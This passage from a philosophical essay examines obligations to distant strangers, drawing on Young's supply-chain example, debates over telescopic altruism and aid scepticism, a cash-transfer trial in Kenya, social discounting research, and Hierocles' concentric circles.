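In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) argues that people can be responsible for distant injustice even if nobody can trace a particular harm to them. Her main example is the clothing industry, and she describes the Philippine supply chain of the American department store J.C. Penney, using a 2001 account by Kimberly Elliott and Richard Freeman. Suppose an American shopper buys a $25 shirt at J.C. Penney.

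1. A woman sews the shirt in a small factory or at home. In garment work like hers, days of ten to sixteen hours are typical in the busy season, and employers often pay less than the legal minimum.
2. The factory works for a Philippine clothing contractor, which works for an exporter called Robillard Resources.
3. The exporter follows instructions from an American importer, Renzo.
4. Renzo sells the finished shirt to J.C. Penney, which sells it to the shopper.

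Wages often make up less than 6 per cent of the retail price, so the workers who sewed the $25 shirt may share less than $1.50. The factory owner says he would lose the order if he paid more. The exporter faces pressure from the importer, and the government fears losing investment to other poor countries. Each of them has a point, which is why Young thinks blame isn't enough. Courts should punish a manager who has workers beaten, and governments deserve blame for failing to enforce their labour laws, but even then the pressure on wages would continue.

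In Young's social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it, even if they have broken no rule. The shopper's refusal to buy will not raise anybody's pay by itself, so she has to join with others, for example by persuading her city to buy uniforms only from suppliers that respect workers' rights, as Milwaukee's council voted to do in 2003. Young thinks the seamstress shares this responsibility because she has the strongest interest in change and knows the factory. But where employers fire or attack union organisers, she will need support from people abroad.

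Young speaks directly about shoppers. The other entries in the table apply each author's principles to this one.

| Author | What the shopper owes the seamstress as a matter of justice |
|---|---|
| Kant | Peaceful trade that nobody has imposed by force, but no particular wage |
| Beitz (1979) | Support for global rules that benefit the worst off as much as possible |
| Rawls | Nothing as an individual. Her country owes the Philippines fair terms of trade |
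| Nagel | Nothing beyond humanitarian duties |
| Sangiovanni | Less than the equality she owes people who maintain the same state |
| Abizadeh | Fair global institutions, if Rawls's theory is right |
| Pogge | Compensation for her share of the harm that unjust rules do |
| Young | Action with others to change the industry |

Nagel considers a similar case, a Philippine worker who assembles his computer. He finds it natural to think that trade might create a weaker version of citizens' duties, but he doubts that trade rules involve enough collective action to create even these weaker duties.

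For Pogge, a shopper owes compensation mainly as a citizen whose government imposes the rules, so she owes it even if she never buys the shirt. For Young, she is responsible because of what she does, so it is less clear what she owes once she stops buying. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) examines what "connection" means here. The model needs an answer because almost everyone is connected to a great many injustices through food, fuel, phones and savings. Young accepts that nobody can work on all of them. In a longer version of the article, Young (2006) suggests that people consider how much power they have over a process, how much they benefit from it, what interest they have in changing it, and whether they belong to groups that can act together.

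Her account also suggests a way to make a distant person seem less foreign without appealing to similarity. A leaflet that traces the shirt back to the sewing room shows the shopper her connection to the worker. Both the connection and the duty existed before she read it.

### A country that trades with no one

The people of a hypothetical island have never traded with outsiders. Nobody emigrates, and no foreign ships or smoke reach the island. Drought ruins the harvest, and a passing pilot sees that the islanders are starving.

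For most of these authors, the islanders have few claims of justice or none.

- **Kant** would let them turn the pilot away, as he thought China and Japan could, and would forbid the pilot's country to conquer them. Feeding them is a matter of beneficence and not of right.
- **Beitz** in 1979 accepted that the difference principle doesn't apply to self-sufficient societies, but he thought such societies could still owe one another a fair share of natural resources. Nobody deserves to live on top of a gold mine, and resources, unlike talents, are not part of anyone's self. If the island is barren, its people have a claim of justice to some of what richer land produces. If its land is as good as anyone else's, only a duty of mutual aid remains. His later argument from moral personality gives the islanders the same claims as everyone else.
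- **Rawls** applies his duty of assistance to the island if it can't support decent institutions, since that duty never depended on trade.
- **Nagel** openly accepts that justice in his sense doesn't reach the island. Humanitarian duties do, and they require rich countries to relieve the famine.
- **Sangiovanni** can say much the same, since no outsider has helped to maintain the island's institutions.
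- **Pogge's** argument requires no compensation, because no foreign rule or past wrong has contributed to the famine. He offers that argument in addition to the general duty to help, which he doesn't deny.
- **Young** says it is "not enough to say that the others are human" to establish obligations of justice. She keeps the basic moral respect that everyone owes to every person.

Abizadeh considers a variation in which two closed societies never deal with each other, but one poisons the other's rivers and air. Some philosophers would say these effects are enough for justice to apply. Abizadeh leaves the question open.

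These views would be troubling if they let a rich country escape its duties by cutting its ties, as a strict theory of reciprocity seemed to allow with the ban on Yemeni fish. If the United States banned Philippine clothing, Beitz and Young could say that the ban would itself severely affect the seamstress, and that years of buying her shirts left obligations to her that remain. These arguments cover the seamstress but not the islanders, who have no such history.

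Anyone who meets the humanitarian duty would still give the islanders food. But the islanders could not demand a share of the world's wealth beyond what keeps them alive and able to run their own affairs, unless Beitz is right about resources or moral personality. So the duty to relieve the hunger of the child in Yemen applies whether or not anyone has traced a trade route between her village and the reader's town. Shared institutions matter more to what she could claim once she has been fed.

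## Whether we know distant people well enough to help them

The reader of the email may owe the child in Yemen food, but he has never met her and can't see what becomes of his money. Singer conceded that being better placed to judge a need can be a reason to help someone nearby first. Some critics of aid go much further and think closeness matters because it shows us what other people need, and because people close to us can object when we get it wrong.

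In *Bleak House* (1853), Dickens combined this criticism with the charge that philanthropists neglect their own families. Mrs Jellyby plans to settle up to two hundred families at Borrioboola-Gha, on the left bank of the Niger, to grow coffee and educate the natives. While she works on this, one small boy gets his head stuck in the railings outside her house and another falls down a flight of stairs. She also knows very little about Africa. She assures a visitor that the climate is the finest in the world, and the project collapses when the local king wants to sell the people who have survived the climate for rum. Chappell answers the charge of neglect by blaming her as a parent, but her ignorance of Africa would have made her a bad philanthropist even if she had no children.

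### Telescopic altruism

Dickens called the chapter of *Bleak House* that introduces Mrs Jellyby "Telescopic Philanthropy". *Against The Concept Of Telescopic Altruism* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, disputes the modern charge that some people care for distant strangers at the expense of those near them. Alexander quotes nobody who makes this charge, but the writer Theodore Dalrymple has made it. Skeptical Doctor's *Broken Telescopes* (2025) summarises an essay in which Dalrymple argues that distant crises draw our attention while we neglect nearby suffering that we might be able to relieve.

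Alexander replies that the charge depends on unfair comparisons. A woman who is angry that the Israeli military has killed 50,000 people in Gaza would presumably also be angry if it killed 50,000 of her neighbours. She may worry less about opioids, which kill slightly more than 50,000 Americans every year, but people of all political views care more about explosions than about slow health crises. Alexander thinks nearly everyone cares more about people close to them and that the real disagreement is over how much more. Someone who cares a thousand times more about her neighbours than about Gazans seems too concerned with distant people to someone who cares a million times more about her neighbours.

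He thinks kindness to people near and far goes together because it comes from the same source, a view he calls correlated altruism. He cites a saying of the humorist Dave Barry, that people who treat a waiter rudely aren't really nice, however well they treat you. If the telescopic theory were right, politeness to waiters would be a warning sign. Alexander notes that Democrats, whom he associates with calls for food aid abroad, are also likelier than Republicans to support free school lunches. He adds state maps on which, broadly, Democratic states have less divorce and child abuse. (He also says that critics misread a widely shared heat map of moral concern.)

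Benjamin Ross Hoffman, in *Telescopes Need Good Lenses*, answers that these maps measure differences in who marries and how abuse is recorded, a point he borrows from a commenter called "bean". A young couple in Oklahoma who split up after three years get divorced, while a similar couple in California never married, so their split doesn't show up in the figures. Child abuse rates differ wildly between neighbouring states with similar cultures, which suggests the rates reflect how well agencies detect and record abuse.

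These are good criticisms of the maps, but they only slightly weaken Alexander's argument. He says he doesn't think liberals are better spouses or parents, and claims only that there is no sign they are worse. Unreliable figures can't settle whether they are. Hoffman's own evidence is mostly about people he knows, including families who, in his opinion, underfeed their children.

Alexander's more important concession is that he knows many people who tell everyone else how to behave while their own communities are a mess. He thinks they care about those communities but are so bad at helping that they make things worse. Hoffman could ask why such people would do any better in places they have never seen.

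### Hoffman's argument

Hoffman once invited neighbours whose toddler couldn't eat gluten to come over and make applesauce. They replied with a flyer for a rally against ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. He doesn't know whether they had met anyone ICE had harmed, but he suspects they knew about such harm only through reports, the way people "know" that crime is falling. He admits that they did lend him their sled in a blizzard.

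1. To help someone, we have to understand her and her circumstances well enough to know what would help.
2. People who work or trade together gain this understanding, because they depend on one another and can reproach one another for mistakes.
3. People who show concern for strangers through institutions get reports and statistics instead, and the strangers can't correct them.
4. So we seldom understand distant strangers well enough to help them.
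5. We have a duty to help people only if we understand them well enough.
6. So we seldom have a duty to help distant strangers. We still have a duty not to harm them, because holding back requires only that we recognise the limits of our knowledge.

We know distant people less well than people nearby, but some kinds of help require much less understanding than others. In the comments under Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten, one reader says that we have more control and knowledge close to home, so we should avoid doing harm abroad but not assume we can fix things there. Another replies that the drunks in his neighbourhood already receive plenty of social services and he has no idea how to help them. It takes much less understanding to give medicine to pregnant women with HIV, which cheaply stops them from passing the virus to their babies.

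Hoffman illustrates restraint with Robinson Crusoe, who sees cannibals about to eat their captives and decides not to attack, because nobody has made him their judge and he has no real hope of saving the victims. But later in the novel, Crusoe rescues a captive who is running for his life from a few pursuers. Crusoe has never worked or traded with the man, whom he names Friday, but he understands enough to help him.

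Neighbours correct one another. If you help me raise my barn and I do shoddy work on yours, I will hear about it, and you may not come next time. Hoffman says that the benefits of this kind of care make up for the effort. But the correction works only for people whose complaints are taken seriously. In Bleak House, Mrs Jellyby's daughter Caddy spends her days beside her mother, taking dictation about the Niger. Caddy tells a guest that she wishes Africa were dead, but her mother goes on dictating. Hoffman praises the early Puritans and Quakers for holding one another directly to account, but a close community that corrects its own members well can still refuse to listen to outsiders. The Puritans of Massachusetts hanged four Quakers between 1659 and 1661.

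Hoffman also makes larger claims that his argument about knowledge doesn't depend on. He thinks the most reliable sign that a community's way of life works is that it has enough children to replace itself. The Amish and the Satmar, a Hasidic Jewish group, pass this test, and he knows of no community organised around concern for distant people that does so without harming others or working on projects its own members think dangerous. Fertility may be evidence of how a community treats its own members, but it doesn't show whether people know how to help others, since a childless nurse may know better than a father of ten what a feverish child needs.

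### Aid that answers to donors

Premise 3 has the most evidence, and economists argued for it long before Hoffman. William Easterly (2002), in *The Cartel of Good Intentions*, imagines a poor man in rural Ethiopia who wants someone to mend a pothole outside his house. He tells a local organisation, which tells the government, which applies to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. They want a strategy paper first. If they approve it, the money passes through the national, provincial and district governments, and the district may or may not mend the road. If it doesn't, the man doesn't know whom to complain to.

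Easterly doesn't blame the aid workers, many of whom he considers able and dedicated. Voters in rich countries pay for roads in poor countries but can't see the potholes, and the people who can see them have no vote in the rich countries. Agencies also have a reason to hide failures, since admitting one puts next year's funding at risk. He says that, by the agencies' own calculation, it took $3,521 in aid to raise one poor person's income by $3.65 a year, or a cent a day.

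He compares this with the book trade in a lecture for the Heritage Foundation, *How Will Greater Foreign Aid Help the Poor This Time?* Sellers distributed nine million copies of a Harry Potter book on its first day, and a buyer whose copy is printed upside down can return it. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) review of his book *The White Man's Burden* mentions a doctor in Bangladesh who found that poor patients were more demanding when he charged a small fee than when he treated them free. But a fee also keeps some people away.

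Angus Deaton, another economist, criticised Singer in the *Boston Review* in 2015. He asked why nobody consults the poor about whether they want Western donors' help, when polls show that Africans have other priorities. Donors rely instead on evaluators such as GiveWell, which ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar. He also thinks aid lets rulers ignore their people. He accuses President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, for example, of "farming" children by keeping more of them alive in exchange for foreign support for his oppressive government.

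Agnes Binagwaho, then Rwanda's health minister, took offence at this in *Angus Deaton's Cartoonish Moral Calculus* (2015). She says that Rwandans achieved these gains together with research and funding partners from abroad. By then, all Rwandans had access to health insurance, and deaths in childbirth had fallen at an unprecedented rate. Her reply is a good answer to the idea that outsiders simply did things to Rwandans, but a weaker one to Deaton's political complaint, because she belonged to the government he was accusing, and he was asking whether Rwandans who disliked that government could make it listen.

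### What $1,000 did in Kenya

Because we can't fully check a helper's record, Hoffman judges helpers partly by their own lives, as a patient might distrust a doctor whose body is visibly rotting. This is reasonable if we have nothing better to go on. A randomised trial is usually better, because it compares people who received help with similar people who, by chance, did not. Recipients still can't dismiss the charity, but donors can learn from the trial what happened to the recipients.

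Deaton objects that trials measure immediate effects and miss context and unintended consequences. He cites treatment for intestinal worms, which GiveWell recommended although a review by the Cochrane Collaboration, a medical research organisation, had found little support for it. He suspects that the treatment works in some places and not in others. Singer replies that GiveWell has explained why the review doesn't undermine its advice. He also says that cash grants don't deny poor people a choice, since recipients can refuse the money or spend it as they like. Easterly had himself proposed something similar, vouchers that poor people could spend on the aid services they wanted.

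In late 2014, the charity GiveDirectly began giving $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof, a rough sign of poverty, in randomly chosen villages in western Kenya. The money came by mobile phone in three payments over eight months, with no conditions, and equalled about three-quarters of what such a household spent in a year. More than 10,500 households received it. Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, later asked families in all 653 study villages about their children and recorded over 100,000 births.

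In recipient households with a pregnancy during the payment period, deaths before the age of one fell by 48 per cent, from roughly 40 per thousand births to 21. Deaths before the age of five fell by 45 per cent. Women in the last three months of pregnancy or the first three months after birth worked 24 fewer hours a week, a drop of 53 per cent, and hospital births rose by 45 per cent. Births also rose by a tenth for a while, but a change in who was having babies can't explain the result, because deaths fell most among children whose mothers were already pregnant when they heard about the money. The main comparison covers 6,347 births, and infant deaths are rare, so the true effect could be much smaller than 48 per cent, though even half of that would be large.

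The result counts against Deaton's statement that children are not dying for lack of a few thousand dollars. He is right, though, that poor health systems matter. A Kenyan government programme was supposed to abolish fees for giving birth, but many women still paid, and a birth in a clinic or hospital cost about twice as much with a doctor as without one. The researchers also looked for side effects on neighbours. An earlier study of the same grant programme had found that each dollar given raised local economic activity by about $2.50, while prices rose by only 0.2 per cent. It did not examine whether such grants make governments less answerable, although sending money straight to women's phones leaves a president less to hand out than sending it to his treasury.

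The programme also shows how little the donors had to know. Nobody told pregnant women to rest. The women knew they were tired and had lacked the money to stop working. But the programme also gives some support to Hoffman's worry about misleading measures. Children's survival improved most in the households that researchers expected to gain least in income and spending, so a charity that chose recipients by how much richer they would become might have passed over these families.

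The effect also depended on timing. It vanished if the last payment arrived before the final three months of pregnancy, probably because families found it hard to save. GiveDirectly has since started working with a Kenyan community health provider to get cash to more expectant mothers. So the charity did learn of the problem from the people it helped, but only years after the payments ended, whereas a neighbour would have heard within weeks.

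### What ignorance excuses

Premise 4 is therefore true of much traditional aid but false of some current programmes. That leaves premise 5, the claim that we owe help only to people we understand. If I can't tell whether a parcel contains food or poison, I have no duty to send it, but I may have a duty to find out. A father who doesn't know why his baby is crying has a duty to find out. Hoffman might say he has this duty because she is his daughter. In that case the duty comes from the relationship, and his knowledge only determines how he carries it out.

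The philosopher Frank Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, defends favouring family and friends within an impartial theory. He argues that we should choose the action with the best expected outcome, and that we can better predict what will help people we know well. How far this favours them depends partly on how much less we know about strangers. Suppose a gift to a local food bank is certain to provide ten meals, while the same gift abroad has a one in four chance of providing a hundred and otherwise provides none. The expected number of meals abroad is 25, so that gift is still the better choice. If it provided only 20 meals when it worked, the expected number would fall to five, and Jackson's reasoning would favour the food bank.

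Possible harms belong in the same calculation as benefits, each weighed by its size and probability. In *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism*, Will MacAskill complains that some critics merely list ways aid might do damage. He says that buying goods from poor countries might also help a company bribe an official, yet few people conclude that we should buy only local products.

In *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, the philosopher Michael Smith imagines a man called Bloggs who has $100 to give either to his child or to a stranger. Bloggs knows that the stranger would gain slightly more but gives the money to his child anyway. His choice shows that he cares more about the child, and better knowledge of strangers would not change that. Jackson's argument about knowledge therefore leaves out part of what parents think they owe their children. But it may well fully explain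 why Bloggs would help a stranger two streets away rather than one in Yemen, since he has no special attachment to either.

Hoffman also draws too sharp a contrast between helping and not harming. We can refrain from attacking people on a beach without any research, but we need a good deal of it to know whether buying a shirt, imposing a tariff or cutting aid harms someone in the Philippines or Uganda. A reader of Alexander's essay says that Ugandan children went hungry when donors withdrew aid over a law on "aggravated homosexuality", which he describes as a law against rape. Another reader replies that the law disregards consent and covers repeated gay sex. Both needed to understand the law to judge whether donors were right to withdraw the aid.

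If we had no duty to help the child in Yemen only because we lacked the knowledge Hoffman describes, a reliable way to learn what she needs would create one. But it is hard to see how learning that she needs food could create a duty unless her need already mattered. The argument is therefore mostly about how to help. Singer says that evidence for a better strategy can't refute effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with one's money and time, because its members would switch to that strategy. This is true of the principle, but a movement that gets its information from its own evaluators may be slow to notice when it should switch.

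One part of the economists' criticism would apply even if we knew exactly what distant people needed. Easterly (2025) argues in *Violent Saviors* that people have a right to consent to their own progress, and that colonial rulers ignored this right while pointing to the material gains they had brought. Someone who knew exactly what was good for a village and imposed it by force would still wrong the villagers. This objection concerns how people help, and it implies that a donor should ask first. It is no reason for the reader of the email to keep the fifty dollars if the child's mother would gladly take the money.

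Making distant people less foreign would then mean learning from them rather than feeling that we know them. A photograph of the child may make her seem familiar, but the reader can't learn from it whether her family needs food, medicine or cash. Her mother could tell him more if the charity gave her a phone number to call when the food didn't come, and published the complaints it received.

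## How concern falls off with social distance

Even if the reader of the email knew exactly what the child in Yemen needs, he would probably still care less about her than about his friends. Psychologists have measured how quickly concern declines with social distance. Their results matter to theories of obligation, such as Slote's, that rely on assumptions about what moves people.

### A price for each rank

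The psychologists Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin introduced the standard measure of how concern falls off with social distance in *Social Discounting* (2006). *Generalizability is not optional* (Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it usually works.

1. You imagine a list of the 100 people closest to you, with the closest at rank 1.
2. The researcher names a rank, say 10, and offers you a series of choices. Would you rather have $85 for yourself or $75 for the person at rank 10? What about $75 for yourself, or $65, and so on down to $5?
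3. Suppose you keep the money at $85 and $75 but let the other person have hers once your own share drops to $65. Your switching point is then about $70, which is what you would give up so that she gets $75.
4. You answer the same questions for other ranks, typically 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

Jones and Rachlin found that the amount people give up falls along a curve:

v = V / (1 + kN)

Here *v* is what you would give up for the person at rank *N*, *V* is the value before any discount, and *k* is how steeply your generosity falls. The table gives *v* for *V* = $75 and two illustrative values of *k*.

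| Rank | *k* = 0.05 | *k* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $71.43 | $74.26 |
| 10 | $50.00 | $68.18 |
| 20 | $37.50 | $62.50 |
| 50 | $21.43 | $50.00 |
| 100 | $12.50 | $37.50 |

The amount falls to half of *V* when *N* equals 1/*k*, which is rank 20 in the first column and rank 100 in the second. Similar curves describe how people value money less when they have to wait for it or may not get it.

The curve is steep at first and then nearly flat. With *k* = 0.05, a person gives up about $21 less for the tenth person than for the first, but only about a dollar less for the hundredth than for the ninetieth. If the curve continued beyond the list, a person would give up almost nothing for a stranger, whether across town or in Yemen. The curve therefore gives little support to the standard view that unknown compatriots come before unknown foreigners. People may favour compatriots for other reasons,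 but a list ordered by personal closeness doesn't measure them.

The list also doesn't include anyone like the child in Yemen. Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, told participants that the person at rank 100 might be someone they recognise but can't name. In *Gender-Specific Effects of Cognitive Load on Social Discounting*, rank 100 is a stranger participants may have met on the street, and the researchers asked them to leave out anyone they disliked. The researchers didn't describe the other person as hungry in either study.

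People can become more generous while their concern still falls off just as steeply with social distance. *Social discounting of pain* describes an experiment in which stress raised *V* but left *k* unchanged, so people gave more to those close to them but not to distant people. The change is hard to see at a distance because, under the formula, if *V* rises from $75 to $90 and *k* stays at 0.05, the closest person gets about $14 more and the hundredth gets $2.50 more. In another experiment, testosterone made men less generous to distant people but not to close ones.

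Many of these studies use imaginary money, so participants lose nothing by giving it away. Booysen, Moloi and colleagues (2017), in *Incentivising the Social Discounting Task*, randomly assigned 117 students to a version with real payments or one without. They found the usual decline in generosity with social distance, and only weak evidence that real payments changed the results.

### Two places where closeness made no difference

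Dozens of studies had found that concern declines with social distance, and some researchers treated this almost as a law of human behaviour. But when Tiokhin and colleagues reviewed studies that used a comparable method, they found that 40 of the 43 groups of participants were American, university students or both.

So the researchers adapted the task for 200 people in four villages in Bangladesh and 44 in rural West Sumatra, Indonesia, and gave the same version to 40 American students. Participants ranked the 20 people they felt closest to outside their own household. The stakes were real and worth up to a day's wage. In Bangladesh the researchers used rice because they worried that money might harm relationships in the village.

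The American students became less generous as closeness fell, by about two-fifths between the first and the twentieth person in the researchers' model. In Bangladesh and Indonesia, closeness made no difference once the researchers accounted for kinship and need. In all three places, people gave less to someone better off than themselves.

The flat line could also come from random answers, since most of the villagers who gave anything switched back and forth between keeping and giving instead of switching once as expected. But their answers varied with need, which random answers would not, and the few villagers who switched only once behaved much like the rest.

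A flat line can also mean that people are equally ungenerous to everybody. The Bangladeshi villagers gave little even to the people they felt closest to, while the Indonesians started at about the same level as the Americans. Since the ranking stopped at 20, we can't infer anything about foreigners from the flat line. The study does show that generosity doesn't always decline steadily with social distance, so the curve is weak support for the claim that human nature limits our concern to those close to us.

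### Whether kidney donors feel closer to strangers

A few people donate a kidney to a stranger. They may feel close to strangers, or they may feel as distant from strangers as everyone else does but care more about them anyway. Those who want to make distant people seem less foreign usually assume that people must feel close to strangers before they will care about them. If the second explanation for kidney donation is true, closeness isn't always necessary.

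Vekaria, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Social discounting and distance perceptions in costly altruism*. According to their university's summary (Georgetown University, 2017), they compared 21 donors with 39 other people. In one task, participants placed figures representing relatives, friends, neighbours and others on a screen, nearer to or farther from a figure representing themselves. The other was the discounting task with imaginary money.

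The donors and the comparison group placed the figures at almost the same distances, but the donors' generosity fell only slightly with distance. They gave up as much for the hundredth person as the others did for the twentieth. If both groups had the same *V*, the donors' *k* would be a fifth of the others'. The table shows such a difference, with $37.50 at rank 20 in one column and at rank 100 in the other. Vekaria concluded that donors don't see themselves as any closer to strangers and "just value strangers differently".

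In a commentary on the study, Kalenscher (2017) suggests that it counters a sceptical argument about altruism. According to that argument, if donors could hardly tell themselves apart from other people, helping a stranger would be a way of helping themselves. The screen task suggests that they can tell the difference. Kalenscher also notes that the donors presumably knew why the researchers were studying them, so they may have given the answers expected of them. This is a serious worry when the money is imaginary, though the donors had already given up an organ.

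The finding about closeness also has weaknesses. With 21 donors, the study could have missed a modest difference. The task may also capture the common knowledge that friends are closer than strangers, and miss a sense of kinship with all human beings. And the donors were studied after they had donated, so the results can't show what they were like before.

Rhoads and colleagues later gave the discounting task to 217 people who had done something unusually demanding or risky for others, and to 58 who had not. People who had given a kidney to a stranger again discounted less, at an estimated rate of about a quarter of the comparison group's. Liver donors, humanitarian aid workers and people who had given a kidney to someone they chose also discounted less. Marrow donors and people with medals for heroic rescues did not clearly differ from the comparison group, although their estimated rates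 were also lower. Reduced discounting is common among very altruistic people, but it isn't necessary for a heroic act. Someone who pulls a stranger out of a burning car has the victim in front of them, so generosity towards an absent person may matter less.

Rhoads et al., in *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others*, ask whether donors are more generous to strangers because they make an effort to overcome selfish impulses or because they value strangers' welfare more. Either could lead a donor to give up $60 for the hundredth person, so her choice alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

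Feeling may play a part even when closeness does not. Earlier brain-imaging research found that donors' responses to their own suffering and to another person's are more alike than those of other people. This resembles Hume's idea of sympathy, but it seems to happen without the ties of kinship and acquaintance that he thought strengthened it.

### Donors and effective altruists

Effective altruists come to help strangers in a different way, since many of them accept something like Singer's principle. Two papers compare the same 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the public. The researchers recruited the effective altruists partly through Singer's Twitter account and a Giving What We Can discussion group, so they were probably unusually committed. The effective altruists said they gave away about 16 per cent of their income, compared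 with about 10 per cent for the organ donors and 4 per cent for the public.

*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) measured how much moral concern people reported for various groups. Effective altruists and donors both reported more concern than the public did for outsiders, stigmatised people and even villains. The donors reported as much concern for friends and family as the public did, while the effective altruists reported less than both.

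This partly supports Scott Alexander's view that kindness to people near and far goes together. The donors fit it well, since *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* found that they had not lost concern for their own group, and in *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* the people closest to them didn't think the relationship had suffered. The effective altruists fit it less well, although someone can care less about their family than other people care about theirs and still care more about family than about strangers.

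Law and colleagues also measured how strongly people endorse impartial beneficence, or doing the most good whether the people helped are near or far. Among the effective altruists, those who endorsed it more strongly gave up more imaginary money in the discounting task. But they were no more likely to pick the more effective charity in a task in which one of their choices directed a real dollar. People with wider moral concern did better on both tasks. Neither measure predicted how much of their income the effective altruists gave away.

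That is weak evidence against principles as a source of motivation, because the comparison is only among effective altruists, nearly all of whom probably accept the principle. It can't show how much they would give if they didn't accept it. The dollar also came from the researchers, so the task tested where people would send money, not whether they would give up their own.

In all three groups, people who valued loyalty to their family more tended to be less supportive of impartial or effective altruism on some of the measures. Surprisingly, people who valued loyalty to their *group* tended to be more supportive. Law and colleagues suggest that altruists may be thinking of a very wide group, such as humanity. But the pattern also held among the public, so loyalty to a community may train people to take on duties beyond their family. That would support the view that concern grows outwards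 through membership. These are only correlations, though, and it isn't clear which groups people had in mind.

*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared empathy and reasoning in two kinds of altruist, donors and effective altruists. In the discounting task, both groups were more generous than the public, and the donors gave the most. The donors reported more concern for other people's feelings. The effective altruists scored higher on most tests of careful reasoning, but were worse than the public at recognising the emotions expressed in written statements.

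Empathy and reasoning ability didn't work against each other. Among both the effective altruists and the public, people with more empathy gave up more in the discounting task, even after the researchers allowed for reasoning ability. This counts against Bloom's suggestion that empathy is mainly an obstacle to helping distant people. But the study measured empathy as a general trait, and a highly empathetic person can still respond more to one girl in a well than to a famine, which was Bloom's complaint. In both groups, better reasoners reported giving away a smaller share of their income.

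Neither paper's main results include a measure of how close participants felt to strangers, so Vekaria's small study is the only direct test among these. It found that donors care more than other people do about those who still seem distant to them. Effective altruists probably do too, since they rely more on reasoning and don't report unusual empathy, but that is an inference. Results from the two groups suggest that concern for distant strangers can come from feeling or from principle, and that it doesn't require seeing them as friends. Both groups are rare, though, and the ordinary discounting curve shows that closeness greatly affects how generous people are, at least among the Americans and students whom researchers have mostly studied.

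### What surveys of moral concern ask

Surveys in many countries find that most people care mainly about friends and family, and less about outsiders and animals, according to *When development constricts our moral circle*, a 2025 review by Marshall, Wilks and colleagues. Adults who distrust others tend to have a narrower moral circle, and conservatives tend to have a narrower one than liberals. For the political difference, the review cites work by the economists Alexander Cappelen, Benjamin Enke and Bertil Tungodden on universalism, which is how evenly a person divides money or trust between strangers and members of their own group.

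Results like these depend on what the survey asks. A questionnaire that has people rate their concern for each group separately, like the one Law and colleagues used, lets them give every group the top score. A task that has people divide a fixed sum does not, because giving more to strangers leaves less for family. Suppose Ana gives her family $60 and strangers $40, while Ben gives his family $90 and strangers $10. Ana gives her family less, but she may care about them as much as Ben cares about his and care more about strangers than he does.

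The same problem affects the heat maps of moral concern that people share online. A map may colour either the ring where people put most of their concern or the farthest ring their concern reaches. If it shows the farthest ring, a bright patch at the edge means that people include distant strangers or animals, not that they neglect their children. Even a map of where most concern goes can't show how much concern a person has in total or whether she acts on it.

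### Children who begin with a wide circle

Marshall and colleagues argue that moral concern sometimes narrows with age. This contrasts with a common view that children care first about their family, then about friends, and only later, as they learn to reason, about strangers.

In one study, researchers asked children aged five to ten in five countries whether a nearby parent, friend or stranger had to help a child who had fallen over or was hungry. Younger children in every country thought all three had to help, but older children's answers differed by country.

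| Country | What older children thought |
|---|---|
| Germany and the United States | Only the parent has to help |
| India and Japan | Friends and strangers generally have to help too |
| Uganda | Friends and strangers have to help, and older children were surer of this than younger ones |

Nowhere did children start out thinking that strangers had no duty to help and later come to believe that they did. This fits what Marshall and Wilks found about physical distance among American children. It also suggests that children can recognise a general duty without first learning special obligations. In Germany and the United States, children seem to learn as they grow up that strangers are excused from helping.

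The review offers three possible explanations for young children's wide circle of moral concern. The first, which Marshall and Wilks also suggested, is that adults teach children a simple rule before teaching them the exceptions. The second is that young children may not yet understand that helping one person can leave less for another. The third is that they may not fully grasp what kinship and distance involve, such as how hard it is to help someone on the other side of the world. If the first explanation is right, children learn the wide circle from adults, so it would not show that humans are naturally impartial.

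The evidence is also limited to what children say people must do. Other studies find that older children give more stickers to strangers and sacrifice more to correct unfairness to others, but the reviewers consider the evidence on behaviour too mixed to settle the question. They also note that even the youngest children often favour those close to them to some degree. The studies of relationships and physical distance didn't ask children to choose between two people in need, so a five-year-old who thinks a stranger must help might still save her brother first.

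These findings count against the idea that each child's concern grows outwards from kin through reasoning. They don't refute Singer's historical claim that *societies* have gradually extended moral concern from the family and tribe to the nation and then to humanity, because a society can widen its circle even if its children narrow theirs as they grow up. They do weaken one argument for partiality, which is that concern for strangers is a late and fragile product of philosophy, so it may be unreasonable to expect much of it. Small children in five countries already think a stranger must help, which makes the expectation more reasonable.

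A wider circle of concern isn't necessarily a better one, though. In another study, American children aged five to nine tended to save two dogs over one person, while adults saved the person even over a hundred dogs. Few people would say those adults lost a concern they should have kept. So the fact that American adults once thought strangers had to help one another doesn't show that they are wrong to deny it now.

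## Proposals for making strangers seem less foreign

The discounting studies measure how concern falls off with social distance, but not whether people can deliberately change that pattern. Philosophers in ancient China and the Roman Empire thought people could, and developed methods for doing so. Each method is meant to extend a concern people already have.

### Drawing the circles inward

The second-century Stoic philosopher Hierocles pictured each person at the centre of ten concentric circles (translated in Ramelli and Konstan 2009, *Hierocles the Stoic*). The smallest circle holds the person's own body. The second holds parents, siblings, spouse and children, the third holds grandparents, uncles, aunts, nephews, nieces and cousins, and the fourth holds all other relatives. The next five hold the people of one's district, tribe, city, neighbouring cities and ethnic group. The largest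 holds the whole human race.

1. Begin with the outermost circle and work towards the centre.
2. Treat the people in each circle as you have been treating those in the next one in. Cousins now get what siblings got, and more distant relatives get what cousins got.
3. Change what you call people to match. A cousin becomes "brother", an aunt becomes "mother", and a distant relative becomes "uncle" or "cousin", depending on his age.

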